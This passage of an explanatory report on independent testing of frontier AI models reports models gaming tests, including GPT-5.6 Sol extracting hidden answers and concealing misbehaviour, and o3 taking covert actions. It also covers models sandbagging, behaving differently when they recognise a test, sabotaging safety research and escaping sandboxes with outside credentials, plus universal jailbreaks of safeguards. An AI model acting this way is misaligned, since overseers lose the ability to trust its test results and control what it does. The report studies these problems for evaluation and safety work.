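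Brundage and colleagues judged that only AAL-1 was feasible in January 2026. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways of protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This group could include, for example, any company that in the past year has built a system less than three months behind the state of the art.

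The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the most relevant at present. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests and check whether it had followed its release procedure. That could expose a company that had reported only its favourable results, but neither auditor could be expected to catch one that was lying carefully.

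The two scales do not match exactly, despite their similar names. AAL-1 includes word probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL2, so an evaluator with AL1 access would fall slightly short of AAL-1.

### A week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Apollo Research and UK AISI each had a week or less to test it, which was fairly typical. That is too little time to meet AL1. The work was an evaluation rather than an audit, and it also falls below AAL-1, which normally takes at least a few weeks and includes some non-public information about the company's decisions.

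The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo Research's tests, but Apollo was concerned that it might have detected that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues think that the company's full reports and transcripts could help an evaluator distinguish good behaviour from behaviour put on for a test. A week would have left little time to study them. Such a test can support at most a statement like "in one week, using these methods, we did not find the problem". This is still useful, because a week can be long enough to stop a model with an obvious fault.

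### What governments have agreed

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings, which few private evaluators could offer. CAISI first reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

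Continuing to test a system after release can be valuable. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) explains that CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. This work uncovered the two security flaws.

NIST's announcement gives no minimum number of days, no computing budget and no promise to publish results, so outsiders cannot tell from it which level of access or assurance these tests would reach. In August 2026 Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That month the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking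 powers*, linked the framework to the summer's break-ins by AI agents. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September.

CAISI's counterparts abroad have worked on a common method through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of testing institutes founded in November 2024 whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The network's *Best Practice*, from July 2026, is a guide for outside evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests. It advises them to decide why they are testing, define the ability they want to measure, and check that the chosen test measures it. It also advises against tests on which all the best models already score highly and tests whose answers may have been in the training data. If an AI model does the grading, evaluators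 should compare a sample of its marks with human judgements.

The guide also sensibly recommends that evaluators score every model by the same criteria but be free to vary the prompts, because a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what that model can do. If they adjust a prompt, they should record the change and its effect.

New evaluators would benefit from following it, but it covers only the easiest part of the job. It doesn't explain how to interpret results, and it leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and trials of how much a model helps people. GPT-6 Astra's restricted release depended largely on these kinds of tests, including expert-led attempts to break into real software.

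### What developers want

Developers have published principles of their own. Brundage and colleagues welcomed the initial best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a promising but early step. OpenAI has since gone into much more detail.

Its May 2026 playbook covers some of what the institutes' guide leaves out, especially tests of agents and safeguards. It recommends that evaluators state whether they are measuring a model's best performance, comparing models or testing safeguards, because each purpose needs a different set-up. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. GPT-5.5 did better in long cyber exercises when the harness condensed earlier work while keeping the important parts available to the model, so a test without this feature would have made the model look less dangerous.

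OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent. This is a reasonable minimum, but an evaluator who used only the developer's software would lose some of the independence that makes outside testing useful. The playbook does not settle how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave, and the institutes' guide omits the subject.

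In September OpenAI proposed letting outsiders examine its safety cases, safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious misalignment incidents, both during training and around release. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that several evaluations could run in parallel for weeks or months. For safeguards, OpenAI proposed grey-box access, roughly what AL2 requires. The proposal was a large improvement on giving evaluators a week with a nearly finished model.

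The same principles would give developers time to fix problems before publication and allow them to request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*). A delay makes good sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules, because there it mainly protects the company's reputation.

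OpenAI also wants access to be proportionate and to respect legal, security and intellectual-property limits. Brundage and colleagues want proportionate access too, but they tie it to how much assurance the audit is meant to give. In October METR went further, saying that evaluators studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI's November contracts gave outsiders less access than that.

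More contracts should follow soon, because the companies that signed a White House accord on AI have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company could meet that deadline and still give its auditor very little access.

### Trade secrets and theft

Companies have good reasons to be careful about the access they give evaluators. A helpful-only model will assist with a cyberattack, so a dishonest evaluator could misuse it. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. White-box access carries the greatest risk, since an attacker might use it to reconstruct part of the model or even its weights. Evaluators also work for several developers and may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken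 AI research from at least two frontier companies.

Developers can manage most of these risks. A developer can let evaluators run white-box experiments through a controlled interface, so that the weights never leave its servers. It can also have them read sensitive documents in a supervised room at its offices. Temporary accounts limit what a careless or dishonest evaluator can reach, and logging every file opened helps to catch one. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. AI summaries would themselves need checking, so they work better as a supplement.

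Cryptographic tools such as secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer, could eventually let an evaluator run tests without seeing the model and without the developer seeing the tests. Charnock and colleagues say these tools need to become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them at scale. Evaluators need to keep their private tests secret because a test loses much of its value if its questions end up in a model's training data. OpenAI has agreed, where needed, not to retain data from outside tests.

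Security measures take staff time, and so does answering evaluators' questions in the weeks before a launch. Standard terms would shorten negotiations, and a single contact person at the company would help with the other demands on staff. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testers, has published a standard with minimum conditions for access. The risk of theft is a serious argument against handing over model internals without protection, but it does not justify a one-week limit, because four weeks of black-box access reveals no more of a model's internals than one week does.

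## Measuring dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards

An evaluator with four weeks and a helpful-only model still has to turn a threat, such as a novice making a dangerous virus, into tasks that a model can pass or fail. They must choose which tasks represent the threat, whom to compare the model with, how much effort to put into drawing out its abilities, how often to repeat each task and how to score the attempts. Any of these choices can make a dangerous model look safe or a harmless one look dangerous, so a score means little to a reader who doesn't know how the evaluator made them.

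### From a threat to a score

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* bases evaluations on a specific path to harm. If the concern is an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should read like an inexperienced person's, and ideally come from recorded conversations with such people. Specialists help check that the stand-in tasks are realistic. The tasks also have to cover the whole path. AISI found that a model's performance could vary greatly between different kinds of hacking, so a poor score on one kind doesn't show that the model is poor at the others.

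A score of 60% on a biology test could be alarming or trivial, depending on how well people do on the same test. The right comparison depends on the threat. To find out whether a model helps novices, evaluators compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. To assess what a model can do on its own, they compare it with skilled professionals.

During elicitation, evaluators should tune their prompts and tools on one set of tasks and score the model on another. Otherwise they may fit their methods to the test and overstate the model's ability. AISI acknowledged that it was still a long way from finding the most that a determined user could get out of a model.

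A program can score tasks that have a single right answer. For open questions, AISI has another AI model grade the answers against an expert's marking guide.

Few evaluators have time to do all of this for every danger, so AISI planned three tiers of testing. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including the report. If the result is worrying, specialists follow up with manual work. A very worrying result leads to several weeks of expert attacks and perhaps a trial with human participants. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but if the automated tests miss a danger, evaluators won't go on to the better tests that might have found it.

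### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure expresses a model's ability as a length of time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a particular type of file from four names, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers estimated.

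METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation tests a new model. Staff first choose suitable software and fix spurious failures on a small practice set. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Programs and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review the flagged runs. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

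METR then fits a curve that links the model's chance of success, p, to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

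The difference can be large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would succeed at about 71% of one-hour tasks and about 33% of sixteen-hour ones. The 27-minute horizon is more relevant to someone who needs reliable work. For a threat where one success in three would be enough, the relevant horizon is about sixteen hours, so even the headline figure understates the danger.

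The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish much faster than people. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How precise the horizon is

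One of the method's main developers warned in a note from METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision. Its estimates are least precise for the best models, because few tasks are hard enough to test them. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of these.

METR estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve each time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite.

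In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of its modelling after correcting a mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The review found that the result for Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the easiest tasks. When the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The horizon fell despite the better record because a few careless failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the estimate at the long end.

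The human times are noisy too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The interval excludes this noise but includes the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which METR considers larger.

It is less clear how well the measure applies to real work. The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data, including figures from OpenAI, to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do on real research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded unaided at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Weaker models had exceeded 50% success on tasks of that length in METR's suite long before then.

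Part of the gap may come from whose time is measured. METR's human times come from people new to the task. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix problems in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours, and the two results would hardly conflict. The ratio comes from a small set of tasks, though, and it can't explain the whole gap. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length.

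METR has since tried to cover more of this ground. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week of human work on tasks with checkable answers, but the figure comes second-hand from The Information.

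Epoch AI, a research institute, tested six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is only mildly comforting for a safety decision, because breaking into a computer has a clear test of success, like the tasks on which models do best.

### A simulated network in 32 steps

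UK AISI's cyber range uses one long task rather than many separate ones. The task is a 32-step attack on a simulated network, and the evaluator can count how many steps the model completes or how often it completes the whole attack.

A small gain in reliability at each step can look like a sudden leap in full completions, while the average number of steps completed gives earlier warning. If a model had a 95% chance of getting through each step and could not retry, it would complete all 32 steps in only 19% of attempts (0.95 to the power of 32). At 98% per step, it would complete them in 52%. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real models can retry and some steps are much harder than others.

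The computing budget strongly affected AISI's scores, and it matters more in a long task because a model may run out of tokens halfway. A simulated network can also be too easy. If nobody is defending it, a model can act in ways that would get an intruder caught in a real company, so completing the whole task shows only that the model could take over a poorly defended network.

Long tests are expensive, so evaluators run few of them, and an apparent improvement between models may be due to chance. Suppose one model completes a test in 3 of 10 attempts and its successor in 6 of 10. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate uncertainty, gives a range of about 11% to 60% for the first model's true success rate and about 31% to 83% for the second's, so the two overlap a great deal. If the models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 37% of such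 comparisons (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples).

The evaluator should report that the newer model may well be better but that the test can't establish this. With 50 attempts each and the same proportions, the ranges would be 19% to 44% and 46% to 72%, and the difference would be fairly clear. Until a larger test is run, the cautious course is to treat the newer model as the more dangerous one, since precautions should not require proof of danger.

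A model that does nothing dangerous in 300 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the highest rate consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures, which may be tolerable for spelling mistakes but not for dangerous behavior.

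The trials also have to be independent. Running 30 similar prompts ten times each gives 300 results, but much less information than 300 independent trials would. For this reason, METR resamples whole families of similar tasks when it calculates its confidence intervals.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A model can score highly on biology questions and still be little help to a novice in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use only the internet.

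Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards.

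That measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result doesn't show whether AI helped, hindered or made no difference. It is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

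The trial lacked statistical power because the work was much harder than expected. When planning it, the researchers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate seen in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

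Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. The participants were ordinary novices with four hours of AI training, and a determined person with months to practise might get more out of the same models. The researchers warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. But the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder.

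The trial is the best public evidence of its kind, and it shows that benchmark scores alone can overstate how much a model helps a novice. But the models it tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so a company that wants to release a much stronger model can't rely on its results.

### Testing the safeguards

Evaluators test a model's capabilities by helping it succeed at a task, and test safeguards by trying to get past them. The result of a safeguard test depends on what kind of attacker the testers imitate, so a report has to state their skill, time, tools and budget. Safeguards that stop an amateur with little time may not stop a professional who can spend a month on the attack.

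One reliable method of getting past a safeguard also shows that it fails against that kind of attacker, while a hundred failed attempts show only that those attempts failed. Averages can mislead for the same reason. GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate was 91.5%, but if an attacker had an independent 8.5% chance of success on each try, they would succeed at least once in ten tries about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may block the account after the first few, but a refusal rate for single requests can't establish how well the product would withstand a persistent attacker.

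Evaluators pay particular attention to universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's experts found one for GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious cyber requests the company had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. The experts also built software to apply the method consistently. Testing only simple prompts would have understated how serious the weakness was.

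A time-to-failure result is the working time testers needed to first get past the safeguards. It is more informative than a pass or fail because it roughly indicates how much effort an attacker would need to find a way through. But once somebody has found and shared a universal jailbreak, the next person may need only minutes to use it. The company therefore also has to notice when the method is being used and fix the weakness quickly.

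The number is also very uncertain when it rests on one failure. If a team breaks through after 10 hours, and its chance of success was the same in every hour, the long-run average time to break through could be anywhere from about 3 hours to about 400. If two products each fail once, one after 10 hours and the other after 40, the gap could easily be due to chance, since the times for two equally strong products would differ at least fourfold 40% of the time. Testing by several independent teams would give a much better estimate.

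If the testers run out of time after 100 hours without getting through, they can only report the time to failure as "more than 100 hours". Under the same assumption, the true average could be as low as about 33 hours. This assumption favors the company, because testers learn as they go and their chances of success probably improve.

A useful safeguard test also includes legitimate requests, because a filter that blocks everything would stop every attack but make the product useless.

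### Weak elicitation and faulty tasks

Evaluators can't tell from a final score alone that elicitation was too weak, but they can sometimes notice it by running the same model in different software. When METR moved from its own testing software to UK AISI's, o3's time horizon on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78 and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of this could be chance, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better in the old software.

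Reading failed attempts also helps. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failures by OpenAI's o1 and found that the model had given up too early in half of them. An evaluator who sees this pattern should try a set-up that pushes the model to continue before concluding that the model can't do the task.

There is often no time for that. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology skills, had four working days to test GPT-6 Astra before release and reduced the scope of its assessment, KPBS reported. Under the evaluators' own standard, at least 20 working days are often necessary.

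The tasks may be faulty. A problem may lack a necessary file or have a wrong answer in its key, or its automatic checks may reject a correct solution because of a detail the instructions never mentioned. These faults lower scores. Others raise them, such as leaving the answer where the model can find it. OpenAI's audits found faulty items in two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench Pro and the widely used SWE-bench Verified, even though SWE-bench Verified was supposed to contain only well-specified problems that a program could check.

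Careful evaluators find such faults in their own work. When METR enlarged its suite in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed 53, or 40% in total, generally because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or shortcuts that models could exploit. A task may be faulty if every model fails it, including models that solve much harder ones, or if skilled people can't complete it.

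METR recalculated models' time horizons using only private tasks, to check whether the models had benefited from seeing public tasks in training. Most horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the drop occurred because the model is good at a handful of public tasks that involve making programs perform better. This explanation is plausible, but it relies partly on Anthropic's word.

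### When the model cheats

Some models pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it. This used to be a minor problem that evaluators could correct for. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours on METR's suite, but that the figure fell to about 6 hours once reviewers disallowed successes achieved by cheating.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the correction overwhelmed the measurement. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The horizon then depended on how METR counted these attempts:

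| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, which is too high to be a useful limit. Excluding attempts that involved cheating also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

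None of the three treatments is clearly right. An evaluator who counts cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, but it may have been able to and taken the shortcut anyway. Counting cheating as success credits the model for exploiting a flaw that may exist only in the test. Skill at finding shortcuts is relevant to safety, because a criminal doesn't care whether a model follows the rules. Evaluators should measure that skill separately.

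METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That was reasonable, but it means the independent assessment relied partly on the company's own results. Better tasks would reduce the problem. Clearer instructions about what is forbidden would also help, since METR thinks the wording of prompts affects how often models cheat. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is harder to correct by rescoring.

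### When a test reaches the real world

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and UK AISI all reported that test environments had let models reach real systems, in incidents separate from the attack on Hugging Face. UK AISI's inclusion is sobering because the institute is one of the most experienced evaluators in the world and has no product to rush to market.

Tests of hacking ability are especially prone to causing harm outside the test. The evaluator gives a capable model tools, tells it to attack a target, and often removes the safeguards that would make it refuse. If the supposedly closed network has an outside connection, a model following its instructions may attack a stranger's computer and treat it as part of the exercise. More realistic tests increase this risk because they make it harder for the model to tell simulated targets from real ones.

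After such an escape, the evaluator also can't tell what the score measures, because the model may have found the answer on the internet or used its budget on the wrong target.

Before the model starts, evaluators can run an ordinary program inside the test environment to check whether it can reach anything outside. During the test, they can record every connection, compare it with the list of machines they built, and have the run stop automatically if one doesn't match. Someone outside the team should read those records, since the people who set up the network are likely to miss the mistakes they made. The final score won't show that a model left the test environment, because a model that breaks into the wrong computer and then completes the task gets the same score as one that stayed inside.

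## Checking whether a model behaves differently under test

A model can follow every rule during a test and still misbehave after deployment. It may have recognised the test and behaved better because of it. It may have deliberately done badly at a dangerous task, which evaluators call sandbagging, and so looked less capable than it was. Or the test may not have included the situation in which the model misbehaves. Better detection of deception would not help in this last case, because it involves no deception.

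### Telling the explanations apart

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters only if it changes what the model does. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. An invariant model could recognize every test and still give trustworthy results.

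To check for invariance, evaluators keep the task the same and change only the clues. In a LessWrong post, Ivanov quotes researchers who added false labels to some of their tasks. GPT-5 refused more often when a task was labelled as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, or when refusal was labelled as the desired behaviour. It rarely mentioned the labels' influence in its final output, so anyone reading only the answers would usually have missed the cause.

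Sandbagging needs a different check because it concerns what the model can do. A large jump in score after brief fine-tuning would suggest the model had been holding back. Evaluators can also look for odd patterns, such as wrong answers to easy questions on one dangerous subject but right answers to hard questions on neighbouring subjects.

Reading the transcripts takes less work. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, staff sampled 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and an AI grader marked 18 as at least slightly concerning. In 16 of these, the model found a way to score extra points but decided not to use it because that would have been gaming the test. In another, from a biology test, it noticed limitations in its answer and chose not to mention them. Anthropic generally saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results. But it called the audit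 "lightweight", and because the audit covered only what the model wrote, it could have missed a model that failed on purpose without saying so.

Recognising a test can also raise a model's capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a public web-research test and decrypted the answers.

To find gaps in a test's coverage, evaluators can take a situation where the model failed in real use and recreate it in the test environment. If the model fails there too, the original test probably lacked that situation. If it fails only in real use, it becomes more likely that the model recognised the test, unless the recreation left out something important. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Anthropic widened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled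 on real incidents.

### Editing o3's reasoning

In 2025, as part of a joint project against scheming, Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. They edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often the model then took covert actions. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about a possible test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

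Editing the model's reasoning while keeping the scenario the same gives better evidence than comparing runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't, because those runs may differ in other ways. For example, the crudest traps are probably both the easiest to recognise and the easiest to resist.

Awareness of being tested explained only part of the model's behaviour. Even with the suspicion of a test written into its reasoning, o3 acted covertly in almost one run in five, so the tests still detected plenty of bad behaviour. Inserting this reasoning had only about half the effect of removing it, perhaps because words the model did not produce itself have less influence on what it does next.

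A model that reacts more strongly to being tested could make a test nearly useless. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 1% of runs.

### Awareness in current models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew attention to this problem in September 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that the model called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time. Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal features that seemed to represent test-like situations. The model then mentioned tests much less and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminded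 the model of its ethical principles, and that it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Even if that is right, a model that needs this reminder to behave well may behave worse in real use.

By early 2026, models' awareness of being tested was interfering with outside testing. Ivanov reports that Apollo Research gave Claude Opus 4.6's strong evaluation awareness as one reason it could not properly assess the model.

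In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that text from both versions included suspicions of being tested more often than text from any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

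Anthropic also had an AI investigator examine the model's internal states during its behavioural audit. cheema notes that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because awareness that made the model slightly more polite in 43% of cases would matter far less than awareness that stopped it from stealing passwords.

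An outsider produced a rough estimate within days. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the line also told the model what the benchmark measured, which few real tests would do. Still, the result suggests that a newer model may react to clues that barely affected its predecessor.

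This casts some doubt on one of Mythos 5.2's best results. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) that it had deliberately weakened. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

The drop from 21% probably reflects some real improvement, not just the model recognising tests. If Mythos 5.2 were as inclined to escape as Mythos 5.1 whenever it took the situation to be real, and never escaped when it recognised a test, it would have to recognise at least 85% of the scenarios to explain the whole drop. That is about twice the 43% recognition rate in the behavioural audit. But the audit used different scenarios, and a sandbox with an obvious hole may be unusually easy to recognise.

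METR's (2026) pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 mainly tested whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR had ten business days of access and ran five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR signed off on the final text. METR stated that it did not try to assess the model's alignment, so its evaluation can't help with these questions. Yet Anthropic's announcement mentions METR's testing just before it presents Opus 5.5 as the best performer so far on the company's own alignment audit, and a hurried reader could easily conclude that METR had confirmed the good behaviour.

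When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found this reassuring, because a company that catches and reports such behaviour would probably also catch worse. But METR also saw the model reason substantially about the test environment, and it could become more concerned if future models show much less misbehaviour, since they may have learned to avoid detection. Developers therefore won't necessarily earn more trust by fixing the visible problems unless they show how they fixed them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* advises assessors to examine whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment, which they can't do from a finished model alone.

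### Realistic tests, real use and written reasoning

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, where the models could sabotage safety research. UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 5 for the same behaviour, using new methods to make the setting more realistic. In ordinary runs, Opus 5 never sabotaged the research, and it mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of them. When AISI started it partway through an act of sabotage, it actively continued in about 0.1% of runs (2 of 1,482), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5.

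These are good results, but AISI also asked the models to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time when comparing pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and Opus 4.7 was right 72% of the time. A model that can spot a copy when asked may not notice one in the middle of a task, but the copies still contain clues. AISI said it could not be confident that the good behaviour would carry over to real use. A sabotage test also needs higher stakes than most everyday work, and a more realistic setting won't remove that difference.

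Evaluators can use records of real use instead of trying to imitate it. Anthropic began 163 of its audit scenarios from real sessions that had offered a good opportunity to undermine the company or its safety work. It also monitors how new models behave when its staff use them. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports that this monitoring found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. These made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions.

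Such records provide little evidence about rare, high-stakes choices, because ordinary work seldom gives a model a chance to cause a catastrophe. They also become available only after people have started using the model. But unplanned events can change a judgement based on planned tests. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Opus 5 as very low. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

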